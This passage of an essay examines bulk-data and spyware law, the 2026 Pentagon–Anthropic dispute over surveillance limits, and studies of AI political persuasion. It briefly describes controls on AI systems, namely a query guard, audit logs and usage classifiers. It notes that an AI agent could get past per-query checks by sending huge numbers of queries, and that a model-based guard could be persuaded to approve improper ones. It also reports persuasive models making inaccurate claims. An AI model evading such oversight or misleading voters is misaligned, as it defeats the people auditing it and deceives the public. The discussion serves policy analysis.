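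The UK's Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 relaxed the rules on bulk personal datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, for example because they published the information themselves. A judicial commissioner can approve a whole category of these datasets, and an agency can then add new ones in that category without asking a minister or judge each time. The Act also extended ordinary dataset warrants from six months to twelve. But it tightened the law on datasets held by someone else, which an agency now needs a warrant with ministerial and judicial approval to examine.

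The relaxed category is reasonable if officials consult each dataset separately. It suits AI less well, because a system can combine fifty datasets, and testing them one at a time can miss what they reveal together.

### A guard in front of the data

The National Research Council proposed enforcing limits on use partly through software. In its design, analysts can reach the database only through a program called the guard, which checks each query against the rules and returns only permitted results. The guard records the query and the results in a log that nobody can alter, and auditors review the log for violations. The Council wanted this software to be short and simple so that outsiders could inspect it even though the data was secret.

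Software can apply some rules easily. The Council's example is a request for every phone number that has been in contact with a known target's numbers in the last month. Deciding whether an analyst's suspicion is reasonable is much harder for a program, so people would still have to judge the complicated cases. The existing rules would also need rewriting, because they contained inconsistencies and conflicting definitions that a program could not handle.

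The same design could govern an AI system that searches personal data. The AI would have no direct access to the database and would send its queries to the guard, as analysts do. The guard should be ordinary software, since another language model might approve an improper query if it came with a well-written justification.

The guard would also need to count the people searched across all queries. Checking each query separately works tolerably well when a person writes a few dozen a day, but an AI agent could send 100,000 queries of a permitted type, each about one person. To prevent this, the guard could link every query to an investigation and a responsible official, and stop at a set number of people until someone approved more. This brings back the scale threshold that controls on use seemed to avoid, although a threshold that triggers a review can be much lower than one that bans the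 activity.

The results need controls too. An agent that stores everything the guard releases gradually builds a second database outside the barrier, so its memory would have to stay inside the barrier or be erased when the investigation ended. Training a model on the data would be riskier, because the model might reproduce personal details in answers that never pass through the guard. The log would be too long for people to read in full, so auditors would need software to find suspicious patterns. In 2015 the Council thought that government, industry and academia had all neglected automated auditing.

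### Changing the rules afterwards

Critics of this approach object that a government can relax the controls once it has the data. A government that repeals a restriction on queries can immediately search years of records, including those of people who trusted the restriction, while one that repeals a ban on collection has to gather the data first. Bulk data is both useful and dangerous in this way because an agency can use it to answer questions nobody had thought of when it was collected.

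The change can happen in secret. GCHQ had been acquiring communications data in bulk since at least 2001, and MI5 since 2005, but the government did not admit it until November 2015. Matt Tait, a specialist who had worked in intelligence, told Anderson that government lawyers would interpret the new Act in secret for most of its life and apply it to technologies that did not yet exist. Better software can also make the same permission more intrusive, even if lawyers do not reinterpret it. MI5 staff wrote in 2015 that machine learning held "additional promise" for the agency's bulk data.

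Defenders can cite a fairly reassuring record of compliance. MI5 reported 230 errors in its use of bulk communications data over 18 months, but inspectors concluded that staff had still accessed the data for legitimate purposes. In 2014 an official who deliberately made unauthorised searches in interception data lost his job. But critics are worried about the people who write the rules, and this evidence only covers whether staff follow them.

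Anderson's remedy was a panel of independent technologists to advise ministers and the commissioner on how new techniques affect privacy, and Parliament adopted it. The panel can warn of a change but can't prevent it. Early deletion protects people more reliably, because no later government can search records that no longer exist. British agencies kept bulk communications data for 12 months, while the NSA kept its phone records for five years. Deleting records sooner protects more people from a future change in the rules, but it also destroys more of the history that made bulk collection useful.

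## The case that targeted use can be the greater danger

A government that wants to silence one newspaper doesn't need a database that covers everyone, because it can break into the editor's phone. Yet people who would ban bulk collection and people who would regulate it both worry mainly about such databases. The history of commercial spyware suggests that a rule restricting only mass use would permit some of the worst abuses.

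### Why few victims can mean great harm

The harm an operation does depends on how badly each victim suffers as well as how many there are. If a million people each lose ten minutes to a nuisance call, they lose about 19 years in total, less than one murder victim usually loses. A cap on the number of people affected would stop the calls but not the murder.

It also matters who the victim is, because many people rely on some victims. A government that reads a lawyer's messages learns the secrets of clients it never selected. A journalist with an infected phone loses sources, and readers lose the stories those sources would have supplied. If a judge gives in to blackmail, everyone who appears in that court may lose a fair hearing. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the Human Rights Council that surveillance technology was regularly harming people "essential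 to democratic life", among them journalists, opposition figures and lawyers (UN Geneva, 2019).

Attackers also choose their victims. A program that hits people at random will mostly hit people with average influence, but someone who can attack only fifteen people will pick the fifteen they most want to silence. If a rule capped the number of people an abuser could target, the abuser would drop the least important targets first, so a cap of 10,000 could spare most of the victims but prevent little of the harm. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that persuades one minister instead of a million voters, or attacks one power grid instead of a million laptops.

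The step about dependence is the hardest to prove, since a source who never calls a journalist leaves no record. The overlap between mass and targeted use also weakens any claim that targeted use is worse overall. A database of everyone includes the judge and the journalist, and a government can search it for the journalist's sources, so a ban on bulk collection would prevent some targeted abuse too. The ban would do little against spyware, which takes data from the victim's own phone.

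### What governments did with Pegasus

The best-documented spyware is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, and it gets around encryption by taking over the phone itself.

The digital rights group Access Now and ten other organisations describe many of the known cases in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in an American appeals court. Operators of the Pegasus spyware monitored the family and associates of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi just before and after the Saudi government killed him. The wife and colleagues of Javier Valdez Cárdenas, a Mexican reporter who investigated drug cartels, were under similar surveillance around the time of his murder. The timing doesn't prove that the spying helped the killers in either case. A Moroccan court sentenced Abdessadak El Bouchattaoui, a lawyer and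 Pegasus target, to 20 months in prison for criticising the state's use of force. Alaa Al-Siddiq, who ran a Saudi human rights group, lived with surveillance for six years. She kept changing her train routes and stood back from the platform edge in case someone pushed her.

The groups of known victims are mostly small. The brief lists 30 protesters in Thailand, 35 journalists, activists and lawyers in Jordan, and 60 politicians, lawyers and activists in Catalonia. In El Salvador, Pegasus operators attacked staff of a single news outlet, El Faro, at least 226 times in about a year and a half. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks became more frequent just before major investigations came out. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that someone used Pegasus to hack the rector of the University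 of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. It counts at least 14 people targeted with advanced spyware in Serbia in 2026, before local elections. A cap aimed at mass use would presumably be set far above 60 people.

This evidence is biased, because the organisations that examine phones for spyware work largely with activists and journalists, and successful operations against criminals tend to stay secret. It shows that severe abuse has happened in many countries, but not what share of all spyware use is abusive. NSO has said that activists and journalists are caught up only incidentally. Access Now and its partners reply that the timing makes this hard to believe, and they seem right, since the Thai infections came just before key protests.

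### Are 1,400 chosen victims a mass?

In October 2019, WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta, sued NSO for using WhatsApp's servers to target more than 1,400 users' devices, according to Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a “momentous win”* (2025). These attacks were probably targeted under either American definition of bulk collection, because somebody selected each victim.

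The number of victims is more ambiguous, because it depends on whether the law adds together the victims of all NSO's customers. Access Now cites 2018 research that found likely Pegasus surveillance in at least 45 countries. If the 1,400 victims had been spread evenly over those countries, each would have had about 31. NSO would then exceed a cap of 1,000 people, but none of its customers would.

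The number of people affected also depends on whether we count those who exchanged messages with the targets. If every infected phone held messages from 100 different people, 1,400 phones would expose 140,000 people. Relatives can become direct targets too. Attackers pursuing the Mexican reporter Carmen Aristegui also posed as the American embassy to send messages carrying the spyware to her son, a minor living in the United States.

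"Targeted" is still the better word, because every attack began with the choice of a person. The business as a whole resembles individually tailored use at scale, except that the customers' staff chose the targets. An AI system could now make those choices for them. But classing the 1,400 as a mass would not help the 14 people in Serbia, who are too few to count as one.

The court didn't have to settle the matter, because none of WhatsApp's claims required a minimum number of victims. WhatsApp relied on the main American anti-hacking statute, a similar California law and its own terms of service, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, and in 2025 a jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop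 Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

She made the cut because courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", as quoted in CyberScoop's *WhatsApp wins injunction against NSO Group*. Mealey's' *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) puts the final judgment at $4,447,190, which is less than $3,200 for each targeted user. The money goes to WhatsApp and Meta, not to the users. NSO has appealed against the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages.

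### Rules that do not count victims

Kaye's report (United Nations, 2019) called for an immediate moratorium on the sale and transfer of private surveillance tools until safeguards could guarantee that governments and others used the tools legitimately. A state that hacked one critic would therefore fail this condition just as one that hacked thousands would. That July, the Human Rights Council passed a resolution on a related topic without mentioning the proposal, according to Computer Weekly's *UN resolution ignores special rapporteur’s call for halt to spyware sales* (2019).

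The main international effort since then is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. It covers commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware and hackers for hire. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary, and 27 countries have signed it. Governments that sign it commit themselves to several practices:

- They use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security or the investigation of serious crime.
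- They follow and record a clear process for authorising each use.
- A court or another independent body reviews what they do.
- They license exports only to a specific user for a defined, lawful purpose.
- They give victims of irresponsible use access to a remedy.

None of these depends on how many people a government hacks. Even the part of the Code headed "Precision" sets no maximum. It mentions proportionality, and an official applying that test could consider the number of victims, but a single unjustified victim is enough to fail it. Where the Code deals with scale directly, it refers to the number of buyers. It defines proliferation as an uncontrolled spread that significantly widens access to the tools, and says AI is expected to make them more available and harder to monitor.

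In November 2026, the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments, including the United States, endorsed them at a conference attended by 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines carry no penalties. Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, reports that Access Now had wanted mandatory kill switches.

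A company can monitor for abuse only if it can see what its customers do, and NSO has given different accounts of whether it can. It has said both that it cannot get enough data to tell whether a customer misused Pegasus and that it could not act on misuse without being able to check. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged in December 2026 that NSO had full access to what the previous government collected. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond, Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.

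The Code for states is not much firmer than the guidelines. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) quotes Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher, who calls the Code "a mere declaration of intent" because it has no way to hold states to account. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, objects that it makes spyware seem normal and anticipates more of it. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, do not take part. The Code is good evidence of what governments think a rule on hacking tools should depend on, but there is little sign yet that it restrains anyone.

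### Whether existing law is enough

Defenders of a line at mass use can accept the severity argument but reply that the law already covers targeted abuse. Police who hack a phone normally need a warrant, a private hacker commits a crime, and a victim can bring a human rights claim. Mass use more easily escapes these laws, because each act may be lawful on its own and each person's loss may be too small to sue over. On this view, a scale limit is needed only for harms that other laws don't cover, so it need not cover the hacking of a single journalist.

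Some recent cases support them. EPIC's *When courts reach the merits spyware loses* argues that WhatsApp's victory shows American courts can try such claims. Polish prosecutors have charged nine people over the use of Pegasus in their country. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court allowed two Bahraini dissidents to sue Bahrain, which had claimed immunity as a foreign state. The vote was 3–2, according to CMS's *State immunity and remote cyber operations* (2026).

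The details of these cases are less encouraging. The dissidents' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), say that Bahrain infiltrated their clients' computers in London in 2011, so it took fifteen years to establish that the case could go to trial. The Polish charges came only after a change of government. Poland's justice minister alleges that Bogdan Święczkowski, a former national prosecutor, requested the surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician. Święczkowski is also said to have received weekly reports on Giertych's conversations, including legally privileged ones. If that is true, a victim who complained to prosecutors at the time would have been complaining to the people responsible for the surveillance.

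Other victims have made less progress in court. In September 2026, an American judge dismissed the El Faro journalists' suit against NSO, ruling that it did not belong in a Californian court. An appeals court had set aside an earlier dismissal, and the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says the journalists will appeal again.

Even WhatsApp has struggled to enforce its injunction. A Meta investigator found 23 new accounts he linked to NSO, but the company withheld details of how he found them because spyware makers could use the information to avoid detection. In October 2026, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt because the evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit in 2024 over a similar worry about exposing security information.

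The defenders are right that rules against targeted abuse mostly exist, but the spyware record gives little reason to rely on them. The attacks are secret, the attacker is often a foreign state, and a government that spies at home may control the prosecutors. A legal limit on scale would face the same obstacles, so weak enforcement is no reason to prefer either kind of law. It matters more for an AI company deciding what to refuse. At least 19 of the 48 governments known to pursue exiled critics abroad use commercial spyware, according to Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process can help combat commercial spyware abuse*. If a company sold to one of them and blocked only mass use, the government's critics would have to rely on that government's own courts, or on foreign courts that might decline the case. To protect them, the company would need a rule that applies even to a single victim, and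 it would have to judge the customer's purpose, which is harder than counting victims.

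## The case for leaving the limit to the law: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that judges its customers' purposes will sometimes refuse a use that the law allows. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, objects when suppliers refuse the military such uses. In 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic over two such refusals. One concerned "mass domestic surveillance", a phrase that AI companies now negotiate over in their government contracts.

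### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", as Judge Rita Lin recounts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

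On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Defense Department contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called its concerns "understandable", and gave the company until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

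Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. OpenAI had meanwhile reached its own agreement with the Department, which made agreements with eight companies in May.

### The Pentagon's argument

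According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Department made clear in negotiations that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. On this view, a contractual ban protects nobody and only gives the supplier a role in interpreting the law, which should be left to the courts and officials who already apply it.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His rhetoric was heated, but the argument behind it is serious. Voters can replace a president and Congress can amend a statute, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers, who could change the company's usage terms next year. If each of eight suppliers set its own limits, officers might have to work with eight definitions of mass surveillance, none written by a legislature.

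The Department also worried that Claude might stop working when it was needed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would cut off its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

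The evidence for this worry is fairly weak. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had it, and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. Amodei had also told the Department that he did not object to the operation in question. Claude has refused some government requests, but in the case Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

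### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic denies that the law already forbids everything it wants to prevent. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. The Supreme Court's decisions in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* dealt with records that police had demanded from companies, not bought. Staff time used to limit how many such records the government could study, and AI removes that limit. Amodei therefore argues that where mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

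A second argument is that a manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. In emails to the Department, Anthropic warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", a warning that doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it seized a veto is that the Department could buy from someone else. Amodei accepted the Department's right to do so and offered to help it switch. A refusal to sell leaves the government free to act as long as other suppliers will sell, but it would come closer to a veto if every leading company refused the same thing.

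The Pentagon's two claims are also hard to reconcile. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a clause forbidding it would burden the Department very little unless the clause also forbids something lawful. The Department could reply that it feared only a company lawyer's broad interpretation of "mass". But *The Atlantic* reported that the talks broke down because the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans, such as their search histories, movements and card payments. If that is right, the two sides disagreed about a real use rather than a hypothetical one.

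Anthropic's position also has a gap, because Amodei's statement gives an example of mass surveillance but does not define it or specify how many people or records make surveillance "mass". The Department could fairly complain that Anthropic was asking it to respect a limit that only Anthropic could identify.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The courts had to decide whether the government may treat a company that insists on a limit on mass surveillance as a threat to national security. They did not have to decide what mass surveillance is.

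Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, and she held that it did not apply to Anthropic. She also held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government's conduct did not suggest that it really feared sabotage. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and the day after it, Michael emailed Amodei a contract draft with the words "I think we are very close here."

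The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the government on September 25. It involved a broader law from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. The test, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Department cannot keep using an old version forever.

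The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. The Department had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety for years. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the opinion: "The nub of this dispute was contractual". This convincingly explains why the Department stopped buying from Anthropic, but is less convincing on why it also needed to call the company a security risk.

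Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited it to subversive acts carried out by deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its terms openly. Under the majority's reading, she warned, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the effect on other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

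The majority's reading has a basis in the text, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary". But Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply chain security better. Almost no software does everything a customer might want, and under the majority's definition, a supplier that states such a limit in its contract could count as a risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

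Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept the clause. Lin wrote that the Department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." The courts can protect a supplier from punishment for proposing a limit on mass surveillance, but the limit applies only to customers that sign a contract containing it.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI also has a red line against "mass domestic surveillance", and says its agreement has more safeguards than Anthropic's had. It has published parts of the contract. The February 28 version allows the Department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It requires intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other named rules, including directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S.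 persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

Critics objected that this added almost nothing to existing law, and on March 2 OpenAI announced two more clauses. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second states that the Department understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

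The published excerpts don't define these terms, so the table gives plausible readings and not settled ones.

| Wording | What it keeps out | What it may let in |
|---|---|---|
| "Unconstrained" (February only) | Monitoring without any rule or limit | Monitoring of everyone, if it follows some rule |
| "Intentionally" | Using the system in order to watch Americans | Data on Americans picked up incidentally while watching foreigners |
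| "Deliberate" | Tracking or monitoring that somebody chose to do | Files on Americans that an AI agent compiles without being asked |
| "Tracking" | Following a person's movements over time | A single search of past movements |
| "Personal or identifiable" | Purchased data that names people or could be linked to them | Statistics about groups, and perhaps records with the names removed |
| "Consistent with applicable laws" | Illegal surveillance | On a narrow reading, all lawful surveillance |

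The amended clause does not contain the word "mass", although OpenAI's red line does. Taken literally, the clause forbids the surveillance of even one American, which is stricter than anything Anthropic asked for. But it forbids this only when done "intentionally". Intent is easy to show when an official picks out one American by name, but much harder when a system takes in millions of people's messages while searching for foreigners. The clause may therefore protect less against mass surveillance, the original concern, than against targeted surveillance. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, called the amendment an improvement but thought the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally".

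The most important ambiguity is in the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". It might mean that the Department must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or that it must refrain only from domestic surveillance that the law prohibits, in which case the clause adds nothing. The first reading is more natural. Agencies can lawfully buy data, so there would be little point in mentioning purchased data if the clause only repeated the law. However, the sentence about purchased data describes what the Department "understands", and a determined government lawyer would argue that an understanding is weaker than a promise.

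OpenAI also says the agreement refers to the surveillance laws as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording supports this better for weapons than for surveillance. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but cites FISA only by its original year, 1978. Congress has amended FISA many times since then, and "applicable" would normally refer to whatever law is in force when the Department acts.

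### One query about a mosque

Suppose the Department buys location records from a data broker. Each record gives a phone's code number, a time and a place, but no name. An analyst looking for a foreign extremist's contacts asks an AI system to list every phone that was at a certain mosque last month. The system returns 400 phones, most of which belong to Americans.

Under "any lawful use", the Department may run the query if it may lawfully buy and search the data, however many worshippers the data covers.

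It is unclear whether Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" covers this case. The analyst did not previously suspect these 400 people, and the broker's records presumably cover millions. But the analyst selected one building, and 400 is not an enormous number. Amodei's concern about purchased data suggests that Anthropic would object, but the Department could reply that a single query about one mosque is targeted.

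The February wording almost certainly allows the search. It is limited to a particular place and period and has a foreign intelligence purpose, so it is hardly "unconstrained". The Department might also argue that openly sold records are not "private information".

The March wording probably forbids it, since the analyst is using purchased data to find out where Americans pray. The Department would still have several arguments:

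- The analyst intended to find a foreigner's contacts, and the Americans were incidental. This is weak if the analyst knew that most of the worshippers were American.
- One search of old records is not "tracking" or "monitoring", which suggest watching over a period. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has raised this possibility. He also notes that "surveillance" in FISA's sense doesn't include the analysis of commercial data.
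- The records contain no names. But a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to link to a person, so the data is surely "identifiable".

The second argument is the most dangerous, because it would apply equally to the next query. An analyst could run a search on a different mosque each day without ever "tracking" anybody, and an AI agent could search all of them in an afternoon. Anthropic's wording would clearly apply then, because surveillance of every mosque in the country is mass surveillance by any definition. OpenAI's wording doesn't depend on scale, so the answer would be the same for every mosque as for one.

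### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI has responded to criticism of the wording by saying that it does not rely on wording alone. Its models run only in the cloud, behind what it calls a safety stack, which includes programs called classifiers that check how people are using the model. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance are also involved. OpenAI says these measures let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract if the Department broke the terms. The Department has also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement.

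This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which the company handed over a model and could not see what the Department did with it. The exclusion of the NSA may matter more than any adjective in the contract, since that agency has the longest record of bulk collection. But detecting a breach is difficult for any supplier. A classifier given a list of phone codes, for example, may not be able to determine who owns the phones, where the list came from, or how many similar lists other analysts have requested.

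The published excerpts of the contract also leave unclear what happens if the safeguards block a lawful use. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, while the contract lets the Department use the system for all lawful purposes. Tillipman has asked which provision would prevail. She also points out that a government contractor usually can't terminate a contract when the government breaks its terms, though some kinds of agreement allow it.

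The D.C. Circuit's decision makes this worse for OpenAI. If a supplier's motives are irrelevant, a company that can block the military's requests while they are running seems to fit the definition of a supply chain risk better than Anthropic did. The Department accepted OpenAI's safeguards and has shown no sign of objecting since, but a later Secretary could more easily use the ruling against a supplier with stronger technical control.

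### Why only Americans?

Both companies' red lines protect only people in or connected with the United States. Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. OpenAI's clauses cover "U.S. persons and nationals", and FISA's definition of a US person includes citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, students on visas. The contract might therefore not protect some worshippers at the mosque, even though they live in the same street as people it protects.

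There is a reasonable case for treating citizens differently from foreigners. A government can arrest its own residents, prosecute them and interfere in their elections, so surveillance at home threatens democracy in a way that surveillance abroad usually doesn't. Countries also need to know what hostile governments are planning, and they cannot get a warrant for that from a foreign court.

The objection to protecting only Americans is that people abroad have private lives too. An AI system that compiled a file on every resident of a foreign city would be conducting mass surveillance, yet neither company's red line would forbid it. Executive Order 14086 already gives foreigners some protection by limiting how long American agencies may keep their data. If mass surveillance is wrong because it watches people whom nobody suspects, their nationality should make little difference. Limiting the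 red line to Americans makes more sense if the purpose is to stop a government from controlling its own voters.

The limit is also awkward to apply. Location records do not include nationality, so a system meant to exclude Americans would first have to examine some of everyone's data to work out who is American, perhaps by checking where each phone is at night.

### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, while both court cases were pending, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, one of the memorandum's principles prohibits using AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance". This is the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute, because it leaves the limit to the law. EPIC complains in *White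 House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

Another principle requires the government to ensure that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic would have met this requirement easily, because it could not alter or disable a model once the Department had it. OpenAI might find it harder, because it updates its classifiers while the system is running and claims full discretion over them. The Department could solve this by approving updates in advance, but OpenAI would then need the Department's permission to tighten safeguards meant to restrain the Department.

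The memorandum also directs agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The law firm expects the framework based on the memorandum's principles of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability to become requirements in government contracts. If those contracts forbid only "unlawful" surveillance, government lawyers' reading of the law will determine whether an AI system may search purchased records of everyone at a mosque, at least until a court or Congress says otherwise.

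## Does the distinction fit automated persuasion?

Surveillance lawyers regard targeting as the careful option because it leaves other people alone, but in the law of political advertising it is the suspect practice. Candidates normally campaign by making the same promise to the whole country on television, where opponents can hear it and answer it. A candidate avoids that scrutiny by using personal data to send each voter a different promise. A rule that restricted only mass persuasion would therefore cover the television broadcast but not the private messages.

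American election law uses "targeted" in yet another way, to describe broadcasts that can reach a large audience. Under the federal campaign finance statute, a broadcast about a candidate for Congress is "targeted to the relevant electorate" if at least 50,000 people in the district or state can receive it.

Campaigns now use AI systems that are both mass and targeted in all these senses. Before the 2026 midterms, companies trained chatbots to text like a particular candidate and hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The bots also record what each voter wants, which helps the campaign write later messages. If such a bot is dangerous, the danger could come from its reach, its tailoring, or its skill at persuasion, which experiments can separate to some extent.

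### How much tailoring adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model prompted to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average.

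The table gives the extra points that various changes added.

| Change | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
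| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The personal information included each participant's first rating and written reasons for it. In some versions, the researchers also trained the models on nine facts about each person, such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than one point.

Earlier evidence was mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a 2025 experiment with 900 people, reports that GPT-4 clearly out-argued human opponents only when it had personal details about them. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were "not clearly more persuasive" than a generic one. Since Hackenburg's study is far larger than the GPT-4 experiment, tailoring probably helps, but only a little.

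However, the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about someone beforehand. Even a model without personal information could respond to what the participant typed, so every conversation was tailored to some degree. The experiment also assigned people to conversations at random, whereas a campaign chooses whom to contact. Among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, the average effect was 15.2 points instead of 9.4. Part of the difference may be that they had more room to move, but a campaign still seems likely to gain much more by using its data to find the right people than by using it to rewrite its arguments.

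The most effective technique was to supply a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and storytelling and appeals to moral values did worse than plain facts. But many of the claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Voters, debaters and donors

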